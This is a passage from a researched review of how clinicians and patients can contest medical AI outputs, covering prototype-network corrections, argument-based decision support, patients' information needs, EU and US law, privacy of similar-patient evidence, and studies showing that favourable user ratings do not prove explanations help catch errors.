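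Such corrections are needed because PIP-Net can still rely on clinically irrelevant features, as *PiPViT* (2025) notes. Suppose dermatologists often place a ruler beside moles that worry them, and a model learns a prototype of the ruler's markings. It then misclassifies a harmless mole beside a ruler as a melanoma. As in the fetal ultrasound example, removing one match can reverse the output. Without the ruler prototype, the model correctly predicts a benign mole.

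That settles one case, but the change also affects every other photograph with a ruler. Suppose the developers retest the model on 1,000 photographs and get the following results.

| Photographs | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 800 without a ruler | 640 | 640 |
| 140 melanomas with a ruler | 140 | 105 |
| 60 benign moles with a ruler | 0 | 45 |
| All 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 790 (79%) |

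The corrected model raises 45 fewer false alarms but misses 35 melanomas that the old one caught only because of the ruler. Overall accuracy rises by one point, so the missed cancers would not be visible from that figure alone. The objection to the ruler was sound, because the old model would have called every mole a melanoma in a clinic that always uses a ruler. But a hospital could not responsibly install the new version without another way to find those 35 cancers.

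### Choosing another model that is equally accurate

Switching off a prototype leaves the other weights at values that suited the old model. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Proto-RSet, that adjusts them as well. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well, often by different reasoning. Proto-RSet keeps the embeddings and prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet and builds its set from all the models whose final-layer weights keep the training loss below a chosen limit. When a user rejects a prototype, it searches this set for a model that gives the prototype a weight of zero.

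The method is fast because the loss near the best set of weights is roughly a quadratic function of the changes to them. Take a model with two prototypes, both with a weight of 1, that tend to match the same images. Let *a* and *b* be the changes in their weights, and suppose that

extra loss = ½ (*a*² + 1.6*ab* + *b*²)

Switching off the first prototype and changing nothing else means *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, which adds 0.5 to the loss. If the second prototype's weight also rises from 1 to 1.8, so that *b* = 0.8, the extra loss is 0.18. A limit of 0.2 on the extra loss rules out the first change but allows the second. If the limit were 0.1, no value of *b* would meet it, and the software would report that it could not remove the prototype. In one real example from Donnelly and colleagues, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different one.

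Donnelly and colleagues tested the method with 31 lay people recruited online. They added coloured squares to training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, so that the model learned to recognise some birds by their squares. Participants looked through the prototypes and removed those that focused entirely on a square, averaging 81 removals in about 34 minutes. The researchers then used four methods to apply each participant's removals.

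| Method | Average computing time | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 points |
| Set the weights to zero, then retrain the final layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| Retrain the network with penalties (ProtoPDebug) | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

Letting the other weights adjust therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost by simply switching off the rejected prototypes. Retraining the final layer was nearly as accurate as Proto-RSet, but it did not guarantee that the rejected prototypes stayed out of the model. ProtoPDebug had the highest average accuracy, but its results varied widely, and some of its models were much less accurate than the original.

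The medical test used photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. The researchers themselves identified 10 of the model's 21 prototypes as either missing the lesion or duplicating another prototype. Removing nine of these produced the small gain in accuracy. Proto-RSet flagged that the tenth could not be removed without exceeding the limit on the loss, and the fall to 57.9% came when the researchers removed it anyway.

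Donnelly and colleagues present the warning as protection against unreasonable changes, but it shows only that the model depends on the prototype to do well on the data at hand. If rulers accompany most melanomas in both the training and the test photographs, removing the ruler prototype will lower accuracy on both, even though the clinician's objection is right. The warning could then lead the clinician to withdraw it. It would be better to test the model on photographs without rulers, or to collect new ones, before deciding whether to keep the prototype.

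### Contesting a rule instead of a case

ArgEval recommends treatments for the brain tumour glioblastoma without using past cases. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) used a language model to turn four clinical guidelines into arguments for and against each of nine treatments. Each argument has a strength between 0 and 1 and a condition, such as the patient's age. For a new patient, the system drops the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet and combines the rest by a fixed formula.

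Suppose a treatment's score starts at 0.5, with two supporting arguments of strength 0.6 and 0.5 and one opposing argument of 0.5. The combined support is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. Support exceeds opposition by 0.3, so the score rises 30% of the way from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.65. If a user lowers both supporting arguments to 0.4 and raises the opposing one to 0.7, support falls to 0.64, slightly below the opposition, and the score drops to 0.47. The system no longer favours the treatment for this patient, or for any other patient to whom the same arguments apply.

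In their test, Dejl and colleagues contested the recommendations for one elderly patient. The system had correctly recommended a lower dose of radiotherapy, but it had also rated a higher dose and surgery above a suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the arguments about the higher dose. They also clarified two descriptions so that the system would recognise when a tumour's location ruled out surgery. Across all 3,240 recommendations (nine treatments for each of 360 patients), the share that matched the reference answers rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

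One objection had a striking effect, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers invented the patients by combining a few characteristics, such as age and tumour location, so many patients shared the same errors. The reference answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The researchers deliberately chose a version of the system with moderate performance, and the correction raised it to about the level of the same language model when asked directly (87.75%). They report only the net gain, which does not show whether any recommendations became worse.

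It is easier to see which patients a correction will affect when developers correct an argument than when they correct a prototype, because a condition such as "over 70" identifies the patients in advance. To find out which images match a prototype, developers have to run the model on many images. If the other weights change too, even images that do not match the prototype can get a different result.

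### Who should be able to change a model

No practising clinicians in these studies corrected a model they were using for patients. Radiologists labelled images for IAIA-BL, lay people removed the coloured squares, and researchers changed the skin model and ArgEval. The studies show that corrections are technically possible but give little guidance on who should have the authority to make them.

Clinicians are often best placed to notice a fault, because they know that a ruler in a photograph of a mole is irrelevant to the diagnosis. But if each clinician could change the shared model directly, its behaviour would depend on who had last used it. In the bird study, participants had the same instructions but removed very different numbers of prototypes (mean 81, standard deviation 45). Clinicians judging medical prototypes would have a harder task, since they would often disagree about what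 is irrelevant.

A radiologist's reasonable opinion about prototypes could harm patients if it were used to change the model. The radiologist who assessed the breast prototypes found about half of the benign ones unconvincing. If she had been able to switch them off, the model would have had less evidence for a benign result and would probably have called even more benign masses malignant, an error it already made in about 40% of them. Some women might then have had unnecessary biopsies because of a change someone made while looking at other patients' images.

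It therefore makes sense to separate the right to object from the power to change the model. A clinician who distrusts a prototype can immediately disregard the output for her own patient. She could also try removing the prototype from a private copy of the model, which Proto-RSet makes possible within seconds, and attach the result to her objection. A group that includes both clinicians and developers could then test the new version on patients whose images were not used in the correction. It would need to count both the errors the change introduces and those it removes, separately for patients with and without the disputed feature. If the group adopts the change, it should keep the old version so that it can undo the correction if errors later appear in patients the test did not include.

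The faulty model stays in use during such a review. If the fault is serious, the hospital could warn users or suspend the model for the affected patients in the meantime. The group should also give a clinician a reason if it rejects her objection, since a fall in test accuracy may only mean that the test images share the fault she found.

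## What patients and clinicians are entitled to contest, and what they would need to know

A hospital that lets people object to a model but not change it must still decide who may object and what information to give them. Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to object, and that an explanation of an AI diagnosis is adequate only if it lets the patient contest the diagnosis effectively. They list the information patients need to do this, and a panel of similar patients supplies little of it. EU law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but that right seldom covers a diagnosis a clinician makes with the help of software.

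### Explainability as effective contestability

An explanation of a diagnosis could be a one-line statement that a machine derived it from health data, or a full scientific account of why it fits the patient's symptoms best. To choose a standard between these extremes, Ploug and Holm start from the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. They ask what a patient would need to know to make use of such a right, and identify four things that a patient may want to contest:

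- *The use of data.* Health records may be sensitive, outdated or wrong, so patients need to know which data the system used and where the data came from.
- *Potential bias.* To protect themselves against discrimination, patients need to know what data the developers trained the system on, who labelled the data and how the developers tested for bias.
- *Performance.* Patients need to know how accurate the system is and how its developers measured this. They also need to know the key indicators behind their own diagnosis, the alternatives to it, and what would lead to a reconsideration.
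- *The division of labour.* A clinician may use the AI as a second opinion or merely ratify its diagnosis. Patients need to know which happened and who is responsible.

This standard is weaker than simulatability, which requires that a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. No deep neural network could meet that requirement. Ploug and Holm argue that their standard excludes no type of model and therefore does not reduce accuracy. However, a hospital can only estimate the key indicators behind a neural network's diagnosis, using an explanation method, and the estimate may be wrong.

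Ploug and Holm also reject the objection that they hold AI to a higher standard than doctors. Clinicians can be biased too, and nobody can fully reconstruct their reasoning. Patients should therefore also be able to contest a human diagnosis, although they will need different information to do so.

Hospitals would have to tell patients whenever a clinician had used AI advice, but would have to provide the rest of this information only if a patient contested it. They would also have to train staff to help patients judge whether an objection was justified.

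### A panel of similar patients against thirteen requirements

Ploug and Holm divide the four areas into thirteen pieces of information. The table shows how these apply to the oncologist's nearest-neighbour panel, which gives a relapse risk of 80% because four of the five most similar past patients relapsed.

| Area | What the patient needs to know | Does the panel show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Types of personal data used | Partly: it shows some of the features compared, but not whether there are others |
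| Data | Sources of the data | No |
| Bias | Data used to train the system | Partly: it shows five records from the whole archive |
| Bias | Who labelled the training data | No |
| Bias | Tests for bias | No |
| Performance | Accuracy of the system | No |
| Performance | How the developers measured accuracy | No |
| Performance | Key inputs behind the decision | Partly: it shows where the patients match, but not how much each feature counts |
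| Performance | Alternatives and their probabilities | Yes: one patient in five did not relapse, so the model gives "no relapse" 20% |
| Performance | What would lead to a reconsideration | No |
| Division of labour | What the AI did | No |
| Division of labour | What the professionals did | No |
| Division of labour | Who is responsible | No |

The panel meets one requirement, partly meets three and does not address nine. If a neural network had produced the 80% and a separate search had produced the panel, the panel would not meet even the requirement about alternatives, because one patient in five would no longer be the model's own estimate. But much of the missing information is the same for every patient, so a hospital could print it on a leaflet.

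A panel can also make a biased score look sound. Ploug and Holm cite a study of a widely used healthcare algorithm in which correcting a racial bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite the same study as an example of health costs not reflecting health needs. A panel for a model that predicts costs would show similar patients whose care had cost little. These accurate records would support a score that underestimated how ill the patient was.

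However, a hospital could meet all thirteen requirements without showing any cases. A patient might then learn that stage was a key input, but not that two of the patients who relapsed had more advanced disease than he has. The panel shows him that mismatch, so he can object to it.

### A basis for contesting, and advice on getting another result

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they also count demands for a review or a rerun. They require the evidence to be strong enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily to overturn the decision. The oncologist's objection about stage is strong enough for a review, but it does not overturn the 80% figure, because a new search could produce the same result.

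Contesting a decision differs from seeking recourse, which means finding out how to get a different result in future. A hospital that tells a patient his predicted risk would fall if he stopped smoking is offering him recourse, and it assumes the prediction is correct. If he learns that his record wrongly lists him as a smoker, he has grounds to contest the prediction. The two purposes often require different information, because advice on recourse has to concern things a person can change, whereas evidence of discrimination often concerns things they can't, such as age or race.

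Much of the research on both purposes concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Huang and Grote's medical example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he were not vegan. This pattern is generally reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so he can argue that the pattern does not apply to him.

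Huang and Grote doubt that many people could do the same. Many counterfactuals can be true of one prediction, and Yaojun needs to receive the one about his diet. He also needs enough medical knowledge to connect it with his illness. An organisation that does not want its decisions challenged can choose explanations that give people nothing to object to.

These arguments also apply to past cases. Developers can produce many different panels for one patient by changing the measure of distance, the number of cases or the outcomes they allow. In the skin disease study, the software showed only images that matched the prediction. Yaojun would also have to notice that none of the similar patients had thalassaemia, which he could do only if the panel listed their other illnesses. Past cases do have one advantage over counterfactuals, which can change only the model's inputs, because a real patient's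 record may contain facts that the model never used.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the medicine, the law and the statistics. With a searchable archive, Yaojun and his case worker could look up vegans with thalassaemia and see how many developed chronic fatigue. The ECG and pathology tools gave clinicians similar control, but nobody tested them with patients.

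Huang and Grote's account assumes that a machine makes the whole decision. They note that when a doctor has the final say, the patient would also need to know how the doctor used the output. Most of the systems tested with clinicians leave the final say to a doctor, so even a perfect explanation of the model would give patients only part of what they need to contest the decision.

### When similar patients can challenge a prediction

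Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactual explanations can show, at most, that the model makes a mistake about somebody similar to the person objecting to the decision.

The argument relies on a rule that many people find intuitive: two people with very similar features should receive the same decision. Suppose a hospital offers chemotherapy to patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, and the model gives one patient 51% and an almost identical patient 49%. If the rule applies, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the rule does not show which. The rule may not apply, because a small difference sometimes matters. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a loan to a 17-year-old and grant one to an 18-year-old, since only the latter is legally an adult.

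Freiesleben and colleagues note that real people who received a different decision could replace counterfactuals, so the argument also applies to panels that show past decisions. Most clinical panels show outcomes instead. One similar patient who stayed well does not contradict a risk of 80%, because one in five such patients would be expected to stay well.

The outcomes of many similar patients can still be evidence against a prediction. Suppose a neural network gives a patient an 80% risk of relapse, and an unrestricted search finds that only two of the five most similar patients relapsed. If each of the five really had an 80% risk, two or fewer would relapse about 6% of the time. If only 20 of the 50 most similar patients relapsed, the result would almost never happen by chance. Either the network's estimate is too high for patients like these, or the search has matched the wrong patients.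 A counterfactual cannot provide such evidence, because it describes an invented person who has no outcome.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision:

- *Equally good models disagree.* Suppose developers train 100 models in the same way and to the same standard, and 70 of them classify a patient as high-risk while 30 do not. If "high-risk" is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about her, and if it is incorrect, 70% are. A hospital that picked one of the models at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about this patient.
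- *The record is wrong.* A patient proves that his tumour was smaller than the record states, and the corrected size changes the decision.
- *The decision left out relevant evidence.* Yaojun's thalassaemia is an example, if the model had no information about it.

A panel can help with the last two. A patient with early-stage cancer whose panel shows five people with advanced disease may suspect an error in his own record, although he could find that error more reliably if the hospital showed him the record. A panel from one model cannot show whether other models would disagree.

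### What European law requires

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest a decision. These rights apply only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If an oncologist considers a risk score and then decides for herself, Article 22 will generally not apply.

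The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "decision" broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the Court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A clinical score that a hospital's clinicians almost always follow might also count as a decision, but the judgment concerned credit. Under Article 22(4), automated decisions based on health data also require the patient's explicit consent or a basis in law for reasons of substantial public interest.

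When Article 22 does apply, people are entitled to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment, although the information the assessment company gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

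A panel of similar patients would not meet this standard by itself, because it does not describe a procedure. For the nearest-neighbour score, a hospital could probably meet it by adding two sentences explaining that the software found the five patients closest in age, tumour size and stage, and counted how many had relapsed. If a neural network had produced the score, the same panel would not show how the network used the patient's data.

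The Court also indicated that it may be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The law may therefore accept a counterfactual explanation of this kind, although Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations cannot justify overturning a decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Similar cases could help a clinician interpret an output, but if the cases shown always match the prediction, they could encourage the overreliance that Article 14 is meant to prevent.

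Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision need not be fully automated, but the AI must have one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. In healthcare, these include deciding who is eligible for public health services, setting the price of health insurance and triaging emergency patients. Diagnostic software is usually classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 does not cover it unless it also has one of the listed uses. A panel of cases alone would not satisfy Article 86, because it does not show what part the AI played in the decision.

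An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed the duties on high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

National law can fill some of the gap. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian law of 2025 recognises a right to information about the use of AI in healthcare and leaves decisions to medical professionals. The paper proposes that clinicians explain the AI's influence whenever its output was a reason for choosing, excluding or prioritising a treatment. Under this proposal, the oncologist would have to mention the 80% if it affected her advice on chemotherapy, even though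 she made the decision herself.

### The American test of independent review

US law uses a clinician's ability to check the basis of a recommendation to help decide whether software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the rules in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January 2026. Software can avoid regulation as a device if it meets four conditions. One, quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that it must enable a professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

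Similar patients could form part of that basis. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA also recommends stating the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describing in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm. This information matters because a panel of similar patients can mislead on its own. In the lung cancer study, some oncologists thought the prediction rested on the few patients shown.

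Whether clinicians can independently review an output also depends on how much time they have. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent a decision is and how far the software automates it when judging whether independent review is possible. A clinician may be able to compare five records before recommending chemotherapy, but not during an emergency.

A better panel would not change the legal status of most of the systems tested with clinicians. Another of the four conditions excludes software that analyses medical images or certain signals, as C&M Health Law's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) notes in discussing an earlier version of the guidance. The tools for ultrasound, X-rays, EEG and ECG would therefore count as devices however clear their explanations were. A tool that uses only patient records, such as the lung cancer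 model, could meet the conditions, but not if its developer intended it for patients. Meeting the conditions does not give anyone a right to contest an output.

### When the evidence is another patient's record

To use a similar-patient explanation, a patient has to judge a prediction by looking at other patients' medical records. Under the GDPR, a person's right to a copy of their data must not harm the rights of other people, but this does not justify withholding all information.

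The Austrian credit case raised the same problem. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated for other people by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's, so that she could check the information she had received. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that believes the information contains other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

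If hospitals followed this procedure, a judge could confirm that four of the five patients had relapsed. But the judge would not know the details of the patient's own illness that might make one of the five a poor match. The patient would know those details but might not be allowed to see the five patients' records.

To make a past patient's record anonymous, a hospital has to remove or blur details until nobody could reasonably identify the person. Removing the name is not enough, because a neighbour might recognise a 43-year-old man with a rare tumour. The hospital might give ages by decade and combine stages I and II. If the new patient has stage I disease and two of the past patients who relapsed had stage II, the combined category hides a difference that would have justified an objection. Rare cases need the most blurring, and close matches for them are often the hardest to find.

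A hospital could instead train a model on its archive to generate synthetic patients similar to the one being treated. If four out of five synthetic patients relapse, this shows only what the generating model has learned, since nobody observed those relapses and a colleague could not look up the records. Synthetic cases therefore could not justify accepting the prediction, though they could still illustrate which kinds of patient a system treats as similar. They are not always private, because a generating model may reproduce a real patient's record almost exactly.

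**Group counts.** A hospital could also report that 20 of the 50 most similar patients relapsed and that 12 of those 20 had more advanced disease. The patient could still use these counts to challenge an 80% risk estimate, and they reveal much less about each person as long as the groups are not very small. But the patient has to trust the counts and cannot spot an unusual detail in an individual record. A case worker with a duty of confidentiality could inspect the records for the patient and report any mismatch.

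Letting patients run their own searches creates a further risk to other patients' privacy. Someone who changed his own age one year at a time and watched when a particular patient entered or left the panel could work out that patient's approximate age, even if the display hid it. Huang and Grote recognise a similar danger with repeated counterfactual queries and accept that hospitals and other organisations may have to limit how many a person can run. They acknowledge that each query refused also removes a chance to find the evidence he needs.

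## Why high ratings do not show that decisions improve

Patients and clinicians could receive all the information they are entitled to from a hospital and still be unable to tell whether an output is right. Many studies of explanations cannot detect this failure because they ask users what they think of an explanation instead of testing whether it helps them find errors. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which users, nearly all of them clinicians, assessed explanations of AI for medical images. Of the 22 studies that measured usefulness directly, 20 reported a positive result. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes, and two of those reported a positive result.

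### What the 51 studies measured

The review covers studies published up to November 2025 and groups their findings by six outcomes. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome with a dedicated instrument, such as a rating scale or a diagnostic test.

| Outcome | Usual measure | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | Ratings | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
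| Preference | Rankings of explanations | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Understanding | Ratings of clarity, comprehension tasks | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | Questionnaires | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | Diagnostic accuracy | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | Responses to wrong predictions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Results were most favourable when researchers asked clinicians for their opinions and least favourable when they confronted them with errors. This comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes and it gives a study of five clinicians the same weight as one of 50. Six studies are also too few to estimate how often explanations improve safety. If they were a random sample, two positive results out of six would be compatible with a true share of about 4% to 78%.

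The count of 23 positive results out of 34 for decisions is probably too high. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, yet Ud Din and colleagues cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result. They also describe the two-point gain in the fracture study as significant, although it could easily be due to chance.

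Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, 33 of which had 10 or fewer participants. They rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians. Only four studies took place during real or nearly real patient care. In one of them, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. Another reported a significant improvement across three hospitals. The review found almost no evidence on whether patients fared better.

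### A favourable verdict on examples

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations had "the most consistently positive results" of any explanation type. They suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas a heat map only draws their attention to a highlighted region. The hypothesis is reasonable, but most of the supporting evidence is not about past patients.

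The review counts 11 studies as example-based, and the largest tested counterfactual images. To make one, software alters a patient's own scan until the model's prediction changes, so the image does not show another patient and has no known diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of explanation that highlighted parts of the scan. People who saw the counterfactual images reported greater understanding, trust and satisfaction.

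None of these outcomes shows whether the images helped anyone detect a wrong prediction. The participants were also not medical experts. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge this but still include all 118 in their total of 861 clinicians. By contrast, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies and excludes another 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge of the task.

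The two positive safety results come from the fracture study with similar X-rays and the later one with opposing heat maps. Neither system recommended a diagnosis, so clinicians had no wrong recommendation to follow. These studies may support withholding advice, but they cannot show that examples help clinicians contest advice they receive. The second study also showed clinicians no past cases, although the review classes it as example-based.

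The review presents evidence against examples elsewhere. In another study, six clinicians saw prototypes and scores for medical attributes, and these explanations raised their confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result under heat maps and similar methods. Including it with the other example-based studies would have made the verdict on examples look less favourable.

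Heat maps and other highlighting methods had worse safety results. In one study, 10 clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. In another, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. But neither study compared highlighting with showing past cases, so these findings do not show that past cases would have led to better results.

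### Feeling informed and finding errors

A clinician who rates an explanation reports whether it was clear, whether it seemed relevant and whether she felt more confident afterwards. To contest an output, she has to notice that it is wrong, but she usually doesn't know which outputs were wrong when she fills in the questionnaire. For example, an explanation that shows three similar melanomas can seem equally clear and relevant whether the patient has a melanoma or a harmless mole that the model has misclassified, so she may give it the same high rating in both cases.

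People also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. In a study cited by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six types of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood it.

Clinicians will rate a system's trustworthiness even when it makes no predictions. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, 16 HIV care providers used a mock-up with three invented patients. The researchers had set the risk levels themselves and told the participants so. On average, participants gave the statement "This system is trustworthy" 3.9 out of 5 and rated the mock-up 4.3 for ease of use and learning. The ease-of-use rating is useful to a designer, but neither rating measures whether a clinician could spot a wrong risk level.

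Clinicians who give similar ratings can also behave very differently. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 24 intensive care clinicians received AI recommendations for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Explanations made the AI seem more useful to them. The researchers identified four patterns of behaviour: ignore, negotiate, consider and rely. A clinician who relies on a recommendation and one who negotiates with it might both call the explanation useful, but only the second is weighing reasons to reject part of the recommendation.

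Ratings can also understate how much an AI helps. Clinicians in the fetal ultrasound study became less comfortable with an AI that had helped them.

Stated preferences have the same weakness, and researchers sometimes overstate them. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) asked 32 practitioners, most of them nurses, to compare four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. Fifteen preferred written reasons from a language model, and 12 preferred highlighted words from the admission note. Explanations that showed similar patients ranked last for use in real clinical settings. Hou and Wang nevertheless conclude that clinicians strongly preferred techniques such as similar patients and written reasons.

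Many more participants said that examples of similar patients increased trust than said so of either kind of highlighting. However, as in the skin disease study, the software retrieved only cases that matched the prediction. The researchers also checked beforehand that none of the examples contained obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This was sensible for a survey of preferences, but it removed the kind of flaw that a clinician would need to notice in practice.

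### Two experiments outside medicine

Earlier experiments with images of birds and handwritten numbers had shown that people can find an explanation convincing even when the prediction is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested several explanations with lay people recruited online, 50 in each study. Two of the explanations came from prototype networks that identify bird species, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoPNet is the basis of the fetal ultrasound model. ProtoTree checks the photograph for a series of prototypes, one at a time.

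Participants saw a photograph and the matching prototypes but not the name of the predicted species, so they had to judge the prediction from the explanation. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of incorrect ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to pick the correct prediction from four, each with its own explanation. Participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

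Participants also rated their own understanding, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.7 after reading about the method and 3.8 after doing the task. It fell to 3.5 when they learned how many answers they had got right. Several said they had done worse than expected, and nobody said they had done better. Clinicians who rate an explanation at the end of a study often receive no such feedback.

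Even so, participants valued the explanations. Across all the studies, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were at least 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the risks involved.

HIVE does not show that prototypes made people more credulous, because no group judged the same predictions without an explanation. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE's design. Kim and colleagues grouped the prototypes by species and hid the similarity scores, so participants could not follow the network's calculation. Showing more of the calculation might have helped them, but the ultrasound study gives little reason to expect a large effect.

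In two experiments reported in *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), 349 people rated on a five-point scale how correctly a neural network had read handwritten digits. Some saw the three most similar images from the network's training data, and others saw three unrelated digits. When the network was wrong, those who saw similar images rated its answer as slightly more correct, with averages of 1.82 versus 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 versus 1.24 in the second. Similar images had no significant effect on ratings of right answers.

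The effect was small, and participants still recognised the errors as errors. The effect may also have been partly reasonable. In one example, the network reads a 6 as a 0, and the similar images are training images of zeros that look like sixes, so a viewer can understand how the mistake arose. That understanding helps a developer correct the training data, but it does not help a person who only has to decide whether the digit is a 6.

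Everyone in those experiments could read digits fluently. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with 96 English speakers and added numerals from Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. With the unfamiliar numerals, participants took longer and found it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Seeing three similar images did not make up for their unfamiliarity with the numerals, though the experiment does not show that the images caused the difficulty, since participants saw them for both scripts. A patient looking at similar scans would have the same problem.

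### Explanations that let users check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They propose this as the reason so many explanations fail to improve decisions. Their standard of success is complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

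They illustrate this with a maze. An AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right, but an invalid path doesn't prove it wrong, since another path may exist.

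Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people also did so when given only the AI's answer and its confidence. One of those three used nearest neighbours to explain image classifications. The list of failures includes HIVE and a study of sepsis treatment.

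The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. The five successes also involved mazes and question answering, where checking an answer is much easier than in most of medicine.

Two of the problems they describe apply directly to past cases. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma and the retrieved melanomas do look similar. It can also be right for a bad reason. If the retrieved cases are poor matches but the diagnosis is correct, a clinician who rejects the diagnosis because of those cases makes an error. Even if she avoids that error, she saves no time, because she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

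A past case can show a clinician where to look, as with the corner fractures in the fracture study, but it cannot prove a new patient's diagnosis the way a line drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a path. Once she sees the break in her own patient's X-ray, she has verified the diagnosis, and the X-ray's resemblance to the past case no longer matters much.

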